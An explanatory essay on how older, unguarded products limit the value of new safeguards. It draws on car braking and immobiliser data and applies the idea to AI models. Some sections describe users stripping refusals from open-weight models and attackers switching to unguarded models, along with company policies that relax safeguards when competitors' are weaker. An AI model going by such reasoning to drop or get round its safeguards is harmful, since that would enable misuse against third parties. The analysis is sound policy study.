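# How the installed base of unsafeguarded capability limits the value of new safeguards

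## The basic concepts of installed base, safeguard and marginal risk

A safeguard is a feature or control that makes a product less likely to cause harm, or less useful to someone who means harm. Makers usually build a new safeguard into new products, while those they sold earlier stay in use without it. These older products are part of the installed base, which is all units of a product in use or available for use. A new safeguard protects people only to the extent that products with it replace the older ones or draw users away from them.

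A familiar example is automatic emergency braking in cars, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver fails to. By August 2023 all 20 carmakers in a voluntary pledge were fitting it to nearly every light vehicle they built for the US market, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Vehicle Manufacturers Fulfilled Autonomous Braking Pledge* (2024). The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a research body that US insurers fund, estimates in *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) that 28% of registered vehicles had it in 2023, and forecasts 51% for 2028 and 95% for 2045. So although a new car sold today almost certainly has automatic braking, on that forecast more than half of the fleet still lacks it at the end of 2026.

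An AI model released today also joins an existing stock. Suppose its developer has trained it to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, and the refusals are hard to get around. Other models remain available, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run. Many of these also have refusals, but users can train them away or cut out the code that enforces them, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, and nobody can recall the copies. A driver benefits from a new car's better brakes whatever the neighbours drive, but an attacker whom the new model refuses to help can use an older model instead.

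### Stock, turnover and use

S&P Global Mobility, a firm that analyses vehicle registrations, counted 289 million light vehicles in operation in the United States (*U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025*, 2025). That is the installed base for American cars and light trucks. The "available for use" part of the definition matters more for AI models. A copy that sits idle on someone's disk counts, because its owner can start it at any time.

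Turnover is the share of the stock replaced by new units each year. It is lower than sales when the stock is growing. Americans registered more than 16 million new vehicles in 2024, about 5.5% of the fleet, but scrapped only some 13 million, or 4.5%. Turnover was therefore 4.5%, and the other 3 million new vehicles enlarged the fleet. Turnover also depends on what people can pay. A Toyota executive said in December 2026 that the average American vehicle was a record 13 years old and that, for many households, the decision to replace it depends on whether they can afford to. Kirchner (2026), in *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity*, reports this remark alongside an average listing price of $52,635.

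A count of units leaves out how much people use them. Exposure is how much a unit is used in ways that can cause harm, and for cars it is usually measured in miles driven. *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (Axios, 2026) cites an estimate by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. At that average rate, a car driven 20,000 miles a year accounts for one death in about 4,500 years, and a car driven 5,000 miles a year accounts for one in about 18,000 years. If newer cars are driven more than older ones on average, a safeguard fitted only to newer cars covers a larger share of miles than of vehicles.

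A maker can sometimes add a safeguard to units already in use, which is called a retrofit. Hyundai and Kia had sold cars without electronic immobilisers, the devices that stop an engine from starting without the right key, and later offered the owners a software upgrade. HLDI reported in August 2024 that the upgrade was lowering theft rates, according to CollisionWeek. Owners had to accept the offer, however, so even a retrofit can spread slowly.

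Regulators mostly exempt units made before a rule took effect, a practice called grandfathering. In 2024, NHTSA adopted a standard that requires automatic braking on all light vehicles from September 1, 2029, according to the schedule in Foley's *NHTSA Year In Review* (2024). The law behind the standard refers to vehicles "manufactured for sale", as quoted in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), so the owner of a 2015 sedan does not have to install anything.

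### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight model, while OpenAI's GPT-5 is closed, meaning outsiders can use it only through its developer's service or licensed hosts. "Open source" usually implies more than open weights, such as access to the training code and data, which developers of open-weight models often keep to themselves.

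Whether new safeguards reach the installed base depends on who controls the model after release. The developer of a closed model can add a filter on its own servers, and every user gets it at once, whether or not they want it. The developer can also withdraw old versions. In effect, it can retrofit or scrap its whole stock in a day, unlike a carmaker. Users still find ways around the safeguards of closed models, for instance by wording requests cleverly, but the developer can watch for this and respond.

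Developers lose that control when they release a model's weights openly. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that distinguish such models. Access is broader, users can customise the model more freely and run it on their own hardware, and the developer cannot rescind access and can do little to monitor use. Several of these properties are also reasons people want open weights. A hospital, for example, can run a model without sending patient data to anyone, but a fraudster gets the same privacy.

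Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by a period called the capability lag, which Bengio and colleagues put at less than a year in February 2026. When a closed model gains an ability that no open-weight model has, its safeguards restrict access to something people cannot get elsewhere until the lag has passed.

Users can then substitute one product for another. When a safeguard blocks them in one product, they can switch to a product without it. For example, someone might ask a closed model for malicious code, get a refusal, and download an open-weight model that another user has modified to remove its refusals.

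### Accidents and chosen misuse

How much substitution matters depends on the kind of harm. In accidents, each unit carries its own risk, and the harm depends on how much it is used. People don't choose an old car because they want to crash. If cars with automatic braking cover half of all miles, about half of all driving benefits, and each further replacement adds a little more. The remaining old cars don't cancel this benefit and may even share in it, since a car that brakes in time also avoids hitting the car in front.

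People who deliberately misuse a model choose which one to use, so one unguarded model may be enough to make the safeguards on the others ineffective. Imagine ten equally capable models, nine of which refuse to help with a fraud while the tenth complies. If people spread their requests evenly over the ten, the safeguards stop 90% of them. But a fraudster who knows about the tenth model will use that one, and the safeguards on the other nine won't prevent the fraud.

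An unguarded tool may also not be enough, because the fraudster has to know it exists, be able to run it, and find it good enough for the job. Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model. They also say that removing a model from hosting sites such as Hugging Face is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though determined people can still find copies. A safeguard on a new model can thus work well against someone acting on impulse but badly against someone with a plan and the time to carry it out. If the old tool is weaker than the new model, the safeguard still keeps the extra capability from both of them.

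The distinction also applies within a single product. Car crashes are accidents, but a car thief can pass over a car with an immobiliser and steal one without. AI models also cause both kinds of harm. Bengio and colleagues class malicious use and malfunctions as separate categories of risk, alongside a third for wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. A model that gives wrong advice about the dose of a medicine hurts people who asked in good faith, and it hurts more of them as more people use it. If the developer of a popular service corrects the error, its users are better off, even if a hundred old models still make the same mistake. Those old models matter much more if the developer instead teaches its model to refuse questions about poisoning someone, because a would-be poisoner can use one of them instead.

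### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk in the world, or from one product. Marginal risk is the risk a product adds compared with a stated baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, draws the same contrast and adds that marginal risk is generally easier to measure.

In an invented example, criminals would steal $60 million a year with the technology of 2023 and $100 million with today's AI models. A developer then releases another model, and the total rises to $102 million a year, which is the absolute risk of this kind of theft. The new model's marginal risk depends on the baseline chosen. It adds $2 million against a post-AI baseline, which is a moving comparison with a world that includes the riskiest AI models already available. If the new model is by itself about as useful to thieves as all the others together,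 it adds about $40 million against a pre-AI baseline, a fixed comparison with a world without modern AI models. The terms come from *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, which found that developers don't consistently say which baseline they mean.

The size of a marginal risk also needs units. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns against using percentages, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

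Kapoor and colleagues defined the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. They found that most past studies of misuse had not clearly assessed it. Showing that a model will explain how to write a phishing email is weak evidence of marginal risk if a search engine will do the same. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the approach in its 2024 report on open weights and included the installed base in the comparison. It counts a risk from a future open model as marginal only if it goes beyond the risks from weights already in wide circulation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

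Small additions can still accumulate. If ten developers each release a model that adds $2 million of theft, each can report a small marginal risk while the total rises by $20 million. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and notes that most mature safety-critical industries instead judge a system against fixed criteria and a stable baseline.

### The question, and why cars, devices and guns bear on it

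How much a new safeguard achieves while old capability stays available is a factual question, and the answer will differ between accidents and deliberate misuse. Whether the safeguard's developer should be allowed to take the old capability as given depends on what people owe one another. Some companies have already decided this in their own favour. GovAI reports that their safety policies let them lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

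The companies' position has some merit. Safeguards cost money and get in the way of honest users, and a refusal achieves little if it only sends every attacker to another website. NTIA had a related worry, that rules for open models might end up stricter than those for equally risky alternatives. But it added that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. The forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* argues that if a laboratory is so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, learning that a second laboratory is just as careless does not make the first one's conduct acceptable.

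That seems right, but the example concerns an accident. Two such laboratories together have a chance of almost 2% a month, so each adds nearly its full 1%, and its marginal risk is not small. The companies' argument applies only to the other kind of harm, where a second tool as good as the first gives an attacker almost nothing new. Even there, each of two developers can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing given the other's, although together they supply the whole capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also warns that if companies may count the models they expect from competitors, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

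Evidence on the factual question is older and better for other products than for AI. Vehicles, internet-connected devices and firearms are useful to compare because they differ in how they wear out, whether anyone can alter them remotely, and whether users choose them to cause harm.

| Product | Do units wear out? | Can the maker alter them remotely? | Do people choose them for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
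| Vehicles | Yes, over decades | Seldom; new brakes need new parts | Rarely; most harm is accidental |
| Internet-connected devices | Yes, but many outlast their maker's support | Often, while support lasts | Attackers seek out other people's weakest devices |
| Firearms | Very slowly | No | Some users do |
| Open-weight AI models | No, though better models may make them obsolete | No | Some users do |

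Vehicles show how long a safeguard takes to spread when it does so almost entirely through the replacement of old units, and when harm rises with use. Devices show what happens when a fix can be delivered remotely but many units never receive it. Firearms are the closest match for open weights on all three counts. The one large difference is that each gun has to be manufactured, while a model can be copied at almost no cost, so the stock of copies can keep growing after the developer has stopped distributing the model.

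## How old stock reduces the effect of a new safeguard

Old stock weakens a new safeguard in different ways depending on whether the harm is accidental or deliberate. This section illustrates each case with a simplified model devised for the purpose. The models' figures are invented except where a source is named.

### Accidents and the share of use with the safeguard

Suppose a safeguard cuts the harm from each mile or hour of use by a fraction r, and units that have it account for a share c of all use. The rest of the use is as harmful as before, so for the whole stock:

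fall in harm = r × c

If r is 40%, harm falls by 40% once every unit has the safeguard, and by less until then. Suppose owners replace 7% of units a year with new ones that have the safeguard, the stock stays the same size, and all units get equal use.

If units fail at random, a two-year-old unit is as likely to fail as a twenty-year-old one. Each year 93% of the remaining old units survive, so the share of units with the safeguard after t years is 1 − 0.93^t. After 5 years, 30% of units have the safeguard and harm is down 12%. After 10 years, 52% have it and harm is down 21%. The share reaches 95% after about 41 years.

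If every unit lasts exactly 1/0.07 years, or about 14.3, turnover is still 7% a year. But harm is already down 28% after 10 years, and the last old unit is gone after 14.3.

A safeguard spreads more slowly when units fail at random than when they have a fixed lifetime. With random failure, about half of the units that fail in the eleventh year already have the safeguard, so replacing them doesn't extend its coverage. With a fixed lifetime, the oldest units always go first, so every replacement removes an unguarded unit until none are left.

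Cars fall between the two patterns. Jacobsen and van Benthem, in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (2015), found that Americans scrapped 1.6% of two-year-old vehicles in a year, 4.0% of ten-year-old vehicles and 14.4% of nineteen-year-old vehicles. Modellers often describe this rise with a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter sets how steeply the chance of retirement increases with age. A value of 1 means random failure, and a very high value means a nearly fixed lifetime. *Unused power surge compromises U.S. road vehicles sustainability* (2026) uses 3.6 for US vehicles. The middle row below shows the invented stock with that value and the same average life of 14.3 years.

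| How units leave the stock | With safeguard after 5 years | After 10 years | Time to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30% | 52% | 41 years |
| More often with age, as cars do | 35% | 67% | 17 years |
| All at the same age | 35% | 70% | 14 years |

The pattern of retirement hardly matters for the first five years, but it greatly affects the tail. Someone who knows only that turnover is 7% a year cannot tell whether replacing the old stock will take 17 years or 41. This is why *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science*, a 2017 paper on vehicle fleets, treats the survival curve as the limit on how fast a fleet can physically change. Tails differ even between similar products. *Vehicle Survivability and Travel Mileage Schedules* (Lu, 2006), a report for the US road safety regulator, estimates that 9% of American cars and 25% of light trucks last 20 years. A stock also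 has a long tail if some owners replace their units quickly and others hardly ever do.

In this model, faster turnover reduces harm. If owners replaced 9% of units a year at random, 61% would have the safeguard after ten years, and harm would be down 24% instead of 21%. Removing the oldest units first reduces harm more per unit scrapped, because none of them has the safeguard. Keith, Houston and Naumov (2019), in *Vehicle fleet turnover and the future of fuel economy*, argue for retiring the oldest and least efficient vehicles on similar grounds. They also show that freezing US fuel-economy standards from 2020 to 2026 would have raised the fleet's fuel consumption beyond 2040, since the less efficient cars sold in those years would have stayed on the road.

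### Weighting units by use

We define c as a share of use, not of units, because units rarely get equal use. Lu's figures, from a 2001 survey, imply that a car covers about 14,200 miles in its first year and 7,500 in its twentieth. If use declines this way in the stock with a fixed lifetime, the 35% of cars that have the safeguard after five years account for 40% of the miles, so harm is down 16% rather than 14%.

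Counting miles can also mislead, because some miles are more dangerous than others. Nearly two-thirds of the American teenagers who died at the wheel in 2013–17 were driving vehicles 6 to 15 years old, according to *Teens are the riskiest drivers, but they drive the least safe vehicles* (2020) from IIHS, a safety research institute funded by US insurers. Adults who died were much more often in newer, larger vehicles. Older cars also protect people less. *Vehicle Age and Driver Assistance Technologies in Fatal Crashes Involving Teen and Middle-Aged Drivers* (2025) found that, in fatal crashes, drivers of vehicles over 15 years old were 1.31 times as likely to die as drivers of vehicles up to 5 years old. That figure covers only people in fatal crashes, so it doesn't measure how often old cars crash.

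If the cars without the safeguard do 1.2 times as much harm per mile as the other cars would do without it, the 40% of miles driven with the safeguard account for only about 35% of the harm expected without it. The two corrections then cancel, and harm falls by 14% after all. The ideal weight for each unit is the harm it would do without the safeguard, which mileage approximates.

### Misuse and the next best tool

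Suppose one person wants to misuse a new product, C, to do harm. Let h(X) be the expected harm from that person with tool X, where U is the best unguarded alternative to C and 0 means having no such tool. Without a safeguard on C, the expected harm is h(C).

Now add a safeguard that blocks a share e of attempts. The attempts that get past it still do h(C). Of the people it blocks, a share q switch to U and do h(U), while the remainder go without and do h(0). Subtracting the expected harm with the safeguard from the harm without it gives the safeguard's value, V:

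V = e[h(C) − q h(U) − (1 − q) h(0)]

In this example, h(C) is 20, h(U) is 16, h(0) is 10 and e is 0.9. If there is no alternative, the safeguard prevents 0.9 × (20 − 10) = 9 units of harm. If everyone it blocks switches to the alternative, it prevents 0.9 × (20 − 16) = 3.6 units. If 70% of them switch, it prevents 5.22 units. A test of the product alone would show the same 90% block rate in all three cases.

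The formula can be rearranged to separate two sources of value:

V = e{[h(C) − h(U)] + (1 − q)[h(U) − h(0)]}

A safeguard reduces harm in two ways. It denies the users it blocks whatever the new product offers beyond the unguarded one, and it prevents the harm that some of them would have done with the unguarded product if they had switched to it instead of giving up. If everyone switches, only the first effect remains, and a stronger block adds little to it. Raising e from 90% to 99% prevents another 0.36 units, whereas persuading or forcing 30% of the blocked users to give up prevents another 1.62. A safeguard is worth nothing only if U is as useful as C and everyone switches. Companies that would relax their own safeguards because a competitor's are weaker are assuming something close to this.

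A larger gap makes the safeguard more valuable, but the remaining harm can still rise. Suppose everyone switches and C improves, so that h(C) rises from 20 to 24. The safeguard is now worth 7.2 units, twice as much as before, but the remaining harm rises from 16.4 to 16.8 because a tenth of attempts still get through to a more dangerous product. If the gap instead widens by the same amount because h(U) drops to 12, the safeguard is again worth 7.2, but the remaining harm drops to 12.8. So when a safeguard becomes more valuable, the only reason may be that the product behind it has become more dangerous.

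The formula does not include turnover. One copy of U reduces the safeguard's value as much as a million copies would, provided that anyone who wants it can get it. With physical products, a shrinking stock eventually makes U scarce and lowers q, but model weights need not become scarce. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not take back.

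The share who switch also needs weighting, as units do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that the largest open-weight models take money and expertise to run and modify, which concentrates their misuse among well-resourced actors. These actors could probably also do the most harm. Suppose the 70% who switch would each do 1.3 times the average harm with any given tool, and the 30% who give up only 0.3 times. The averages are unchanged, but the safeguard now prevents about 4.1 units of harm instead of 5.22. A survey that counted how many users gave up would therefore overstate the safeguard's effect.

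### A test with car thieves

Car theft is a real example of people choosing between targets with and without a safeguard. From October 1998 the European Union required an engine immobiliser in every new passenger car, but most older cars had none. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) tracked thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. Manufacturers had fitted the device to different models in different years, so the researchers could separate its effect from the effects of a car's age, its model and the general trend in theft.

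The immobiliser cut the theft rate of cars that had it by 72%. Thefts of older cars without it rose by 26%, though that estimate is imprecise. Van Ours and Vollaard subtract one from the other to get a net fall of 46%, which is rough because the two percentages apply to different groups of cars. In the published version of their study, they put the overall fall at about 40%, according to Auto Express' *What is an immobiliser and does my car have one?*. Both figures imply that many thieves did not switch to older cars, since total thefts would hardly have fallen if they all had.

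This method is much better than looking at which cars thieves took. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Engine Immobilizers* reports that 91.2% of the vehicles stolen in Australia in 2000 had no immobiliser. That figure would be high if immobilisers prevented theft, and even higher if they only pushed thieves towards cars without them.

Van Ours and Vollaard give reasons why switching was limited. Professionals who stole cars to sell wanted fairly new ones, and within a few years all of those had the device. Old cars were a poor substitute, so h(U) was low for these thieves. Joyriders could make do with an old car, but scrapping slowly removed those too. Thieves also couldn't see the device from outside, although a Dutch number plate shows a car's age. The last cars built without immobilisers had relatively low theft rates, perhaps because they looked like the protected ones.

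Two of these reasons apply poorly to AI models, because old weights do not wear out and a person can test whether a model refuses by asking it. The block also weakened, and e fell too, when thieves learned to start cars by reprogramming their electronics about ten years after the device arrived.

### Products that cause both kinds of harm

Many products, AI models among them, need both formulas at once. Adding the two benefits together shows how differently they age.

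Suppose a product does 100 units of harm a year, 60 by accident and 40 through two attempts at misuse with the new version, and its maker adds a safeguard with the effects used above. After five years of random replacement at 7%, the safeguard prevents about 7 units of accidental harm and, with 70% of blocked users switching, about 10 units of misuse. By the tenth year it prevents about 12 units of accidental harm but, if an unguarded alternative has caught up with the product, only about 5 units of misuse. The total is then about 18 units in both years, so tracking only the total would miss that the protection against misuse had halved.

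### Safeguards that spread by example

The estimates so far include only the maker's own sales, but other makers may copy a safeguard. A carmaker with a tenth of all sales would equip only 3% of the stock after five years of random replacement, and harm would fall by 1.2%. If every competitor copied the safeguard at once, harm would fall by 12%. HLDI attributes part of the expected rise in automatic braking to the carmakers' voluntary pledge but does not say how much. Credit for such a spread is hard to assign because some competitors might have added the feature anyway.

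Developers of AI models learn from one another too. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that closed developers frequently adopt safety practices from open-weight models, and that improvements in closed systems often inform open research. Copying helps less against misuse, because it doesn't change the existing U. It helps by stopping a better U from appearing. If all developers guard their next models well, h(U) stays at 16 while the new products improve. But if one developer releases an unguarded model as good as C, V falls to the value that comes from people who don't switch.

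GovAI warns that when companies judge their risk against that of competitors, the least responsible company effectively sets the standard, and one company that lowers its safeguards can lead many others to do the same. Dropping a safeguard that has little value under the formula may therefore do more damage than the formula implies.

### When the safeguard itself slows replacement

We have treated turnover as fixed so far, but a safeguard that raises the price of new units can slow it, because some owners then keep their old ones longer. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, and the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Are Vehicle Air Pollution Standards Effective, Efficient, and Equitable* extends it to appliances and homes. Axios' *Teens likelier to drive older cars that raise fatal crash risk* (2025) notes that safety technology adds to the price of new cars, which many families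 of teenage drivers cannot afford.

If a safeguard slows random replacement from 7% to 6% a year, 46% of units have it after ten years instead of 52%, and harm is down 18% instead of 21%. That is still a clear gain. But if new units are already safer than old ones, a safeguard that slows replacement can leave harm higher than it would have been. For example, if new units already do 20% less harm and a costly safeguard raises this to 22% with the same slowdown, harm is down 10.1% after ten years, compared with 10.3% without the safeguard. This is because slower replacement also delays the improvements that were coming anyway.

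Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, reviewed the evidence on environmental rules that are stricter for newer units. Empirical studies confirmed that such rules delay replacement and raise the total cost of cutting pollution, and that in some cases they have slowed environmental progress. Jacobsen and van Benthem estimated that a 1% rise in a used vehicle's value lowers its chance of being scrapped by about 0.7%, and that 13–16% of the fuel savings expected from efficiency standards are lost because owners keep older vehicles longer.

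On that estimate, used prices would have to rise by about 20% to slow turnover from 7% to 6%. A safeguard that raised them by 2% would slow it only to about 6.9%. So delayed replacement usually removes only part of a cheap safeguard's benefit. It risks reversing the benefit mainly when a safeguard is expensive and does little.

People may keep using old units if a safeguard makes new ones less useful, just as they may if it makes new ones more expensive. If a chatbot's new safeguard also blocks many harmless questions, some honest users will stay with an older model or switch to another developer's. If a tenth of use moves to models without the safeguard, a tenth of its benefit against accidents is lost. The developer can stop users from staying with its older model by withdrawing it, but it can't withdraw a model that somebody else has released.

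## Vehicles and the decades a safety feature takes to spread

The best records of a safeguard spreading through an installed base come from cars. American states register every vehicle, its identification number shows the model year, and the police report most serious crashes. Since 2012, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) has published forecasts of how safety features will spread, and some of the features are now old enough for us to compare the forecasts with what happened.

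### How HLDI makes its forecasts

HLDI starts with counts of registered vehicles by make, series (a model such as the Honda Accord) and model year. It also records whether a given feature was standard, optional or unavailable on each series in each model year. Together these records show how much of the fleet could have had the feature in any past year. HLDI's May 2024 bulletin uses registrations from 1976 to 2023.

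To project the fleet forward, HLDI adds new vehicles and removes old ones. It assumes that new registrations will grow by 0.7% a year, the average rate over the previous 30 years. It also estimates the share of vehicles that drop off the register at each age. For example, it compares the number of 2008 models registered in 2013 with the number in 2012, then averages the result with those for other model years at the same age. It lowers these rates slightly for each later model year, because vehicles have been lasting longer.

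In the last step, HLDI uses regression to fit an S-shaped curve to the share of registrations with the feature, with only calendar year and model year as inputs, and extends the curve to 2050. The curve approaches 100% very slowly. Nobody knows whether a real fleet does the same, since no feature has got that far and some owners may keep old cars indefinitely as collectables. HLDI therefore forecasts when a feature will reach 95% of the fleet.

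HLDI calls a feature "available" on a vehicle if the model came with it as standard or as an option, but calls the vehicle "equipped" only if it has the feature. In 2023, automatic emergency braking was standard on 20.6% of registered vehicles and optional on another 15.7%, so it was available on 36.3%. HLDI estimated that only 27.5% were equipped, which implies that buyers took the option about 44% of the time. It based the estimate on identification numbers from 13 carmakers and extended it to other makes by comparing vehicles of similar age, size, class and price. Counting every optional system as fitted would make a feature seem to reach half of the fleet one to five years too early.

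### From the first model to 95% of the fleet

Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to keep a car from skidding, first appeared in model year 1995, and NHTSA has required it on new light vehicles since September 2011. Three years after the requirement took effect, the feature was available on 47% of registered vehicles, according to HLDI's 2015 bulletin. By 2023 it was available on 80%, and HLDI expects 95% in 2034.

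Automatic braking is further behind. It was standard on 78% of model series in 2023, but only about 28% of vehicles on the road had it. HLDI forecast that this share would reach 51% in 2028. Its May 2025 bulletin has a similar forecast of 55% for 2029, according to the National Safety Council, an American safety charity. A straight line between the 2023 estimate and the 2028 forecast gives about 42% for 2026.

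| Feature | First model year | On nearly all new light vehicles | Share of fleet in 2023 | Forecast to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | 1995 | 2011, by law | 80% (available) | 2034 |
| Rear camera | 2002 | 2018, by law | 57% (equipped) | 2040 |
| Automatic braking | 2006 | 2023, by voluntary pledge | 28% (equipped) | 2045 |

All three features took 16 or 17 years to spread from the first model to nearly all new vehicles. HLDI expects each to need another 22 or 23 years to reach 95% of the fleet, although they are quite different technologies. That second period depends on how long owners keep their cars. It is longer than the 17 years in the previous section's accident model because Americans replace only about 4.5% of their vehicles a year, while owners in the model replaced 7% of units.

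The forecasts have erred in both directions. In IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019), HLDI researchers expected 24% of the fleet to have automatic braking in 2023, and the later estimate was 28%. HLDI's 2015 bulletin predicted that stability control would reach 95% of the fleet in 2032, two years earlier than HLDI now expects. One likely reason is that HLDI then assumed new registrations would grow by 2% a year instead of 0.7%. Carmakers can speed up a feature's early spread by fitting it sooner than expected, but they have much less influence over when the last old cars leave the road.

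### How much a mandate speeds things up

A mandate can speed a feature's spread only by removing the years in which some new cars are still sold without it. In 2015, HLDI projected that front crash prevention, including systems that only warn the driver, would reach 95% of the fleet in 2045 without a mandate. Requiring it on every 2016 model would have brought the date forward six years, to 2039, which is still 23 years after the mandate. HLDI found no larger gain for any of the other features it studied.

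Six years understates the benefit of a mandate, because a mandate also raises coverage in the years before the fleet reaches 95%. New vehicles make up roughly 5% of the fleet each year, so if half of them would have had a feature anyway, requiring it on all of them raises coverage by about 2.5 percentage points a year. After six years, an extra 15% of vehicles have the feature because of the mandate, and most of them will be in use for another decade or more.

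A voluntary pledge can have much the same effect if enough carmakers keep it. The 20 carmakers that promised automatic braking had until 2026 to extend it to heavier pickups and vans, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) confirms that they did. The expected early benefits were modest. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, whereas crashes injured about 2.4 million Americans in 2023 alone.

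### What automatic braking has prevented so far

Estimating the effect on crashes requires both the fleet share and a measurement of how well the system works. The best measurement comes from *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. The study linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states and found that vehicles with automatic braking ran into the back of another vehicle 49% less often.

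Police reports don't show how far each vehicle had been driven, so PARTS used the number of times vehicles were hit from behind as a substitute. That number should depend on how much the vehicles are on the road but not on their own automatic brakes. Suppose cars without the system rear-end another car 100 times for every 100 times they are rear-ended. If cars with the system do so only 51 times, it has prevented 49% of these crashes. PARTS also adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and other conditions. Newer vehicles crash less for other reasons too, so it made a further deduction for model years from 2020 onwards.

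This method would overstate the benefit if automatic braking were so abrupt that the cars behind couldn't stop and hit equipped vehicles more often. However, studies that used actual mileage support the comparison, according to PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025).

Each front-to-rear crash has one striking vehicle, and what matters is whether that vehicle has the system. The formula for accidents therefore applies directly. If vehicles with and without the system would otherwise cause these crashes equally often, then in 2026:

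fall in front-to-rear crashes = effect per vehicle × share of fleet = 0.49 × 0.42 = 21%

This is the fall relative to a fleet with no automatic braking. The same calculation gives 14% for 2023, 27% for 2029 and 47% for 2045. So twenty years after the first car had the feature, and three years after almost every new car did, Americans are getting a little over two-fifths of its potential benefit.

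The result depends on which crashes one counts. PARTS found that automatic braking cut front-to-rear crashes that caused at least a moderate injury by 55%, but cut those that killed or seriously injured someone by 42%. With automatic braking in 42% of the fleet, fatal and serious crashes of this type are down by about 18%. Automatic braking has no effect on many other crashes, so it reduces insurance claims by less. According to Axios, HLDI found that cars with automatic braking alone had 13% fewer property damage claims, which implies a fall of only about 5% across the fleet.

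PARTS classed vehicles by the equipment they had when they left the factory, so its 49% figure already includes vehicles whose owners had turned the system off and needs no further deduction for them. Probably few owners do this. Moore (2025) reports in *ADAS and Automated Driving* that observers at dealerships found front crash prevention switched on in 93% of the vehicles they checked.

A large benefit can also be hard to see in national totals. According to the National Safety Council, Naumann and colleagues projected in 2023 that driver assistance features of all kinds would prevent about 249,400 deaths between 2021 and 2050 (with a range from 152,100 to 298,300), an average of more than 8,000 a year. Yet in the same projection, annual deaths stay roughly level because they would otherwise rise.

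### The delayed rule on automatic braking

In late November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying its 2024 standard for automatic braking from September 2029 to September 2031, as Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. The agency's administrator said that the technology had not progressed as much as expected and that carmakers needed time to make it reliable. Safety campaigners called the delay unnecessary.

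The carmakers' trade association also asked a federal appeals court to review the standard in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month while the government reconsidered (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The 2029 deadline stands unless the government adopts the change or the court intervenes.

Nearly all new vehicles already have some form of automatic braking, so the delay will affect how well these systems work but barely change the share of the fleet that has them. The standard requires cars to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight. NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

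The systems could still be better. PARTS found that they prevented 46% of front-to-rear crashes in 2015–17 models and 52% in 2021–23 models. Systems that could detect pedestrians and cyclists prevented only 9% of crashes with them. At that rate, a fully equipped fleet would still have more than 90% of these crashes.

A two-year delay therefore affects the fleet for much longer than two years. Carmakers sell about 30 million vehicles in two years, roughly a tenth of the fleet. If they use all the extra time, those vehicles will have weaker systems than the standard requires, and many will still be on the road in the 2040s. Counting only vehicles with and without automatic braking would not show this effect, because the weaker systems also count as automatic braking.

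### Whether counting vehicles is too pessimistic

The 21% estimate counts every vehicle equally, but people drive newer cars more. Lu's mileage estimates from the previous section, 14,200 miles in a car's first year and 7,500 in its twentieth, allow a rough correction, although they are old and leave out light trucks.

Only about 5% of the fleet had automatic braking in 2018, which means that nearly nine in ten of the vehicles that have it now entered the fleet later. Suppose these equipped vehicles are four years old on average. For the whole fleet to average 13 years, the age that Toyota's executive gave, the rest must average about 19.5. On a straight line between Lu's two figures, the equipped vehicles then cover about 12,800 miles a year each and the others 7,300. Their share of all miles is:

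(0.42 × 12,800) ÷ (0.42 × 12,800 + 0.58 × 7,300) = 56%

Front-to-rear crashes would then be down 27% instead of 21%. HLDI forecasts that the share of vehicles with automatic braking won't reach 56% until about 2029, so drivers already have roughly the protection we would expect three years from now if we only counted vehicles.

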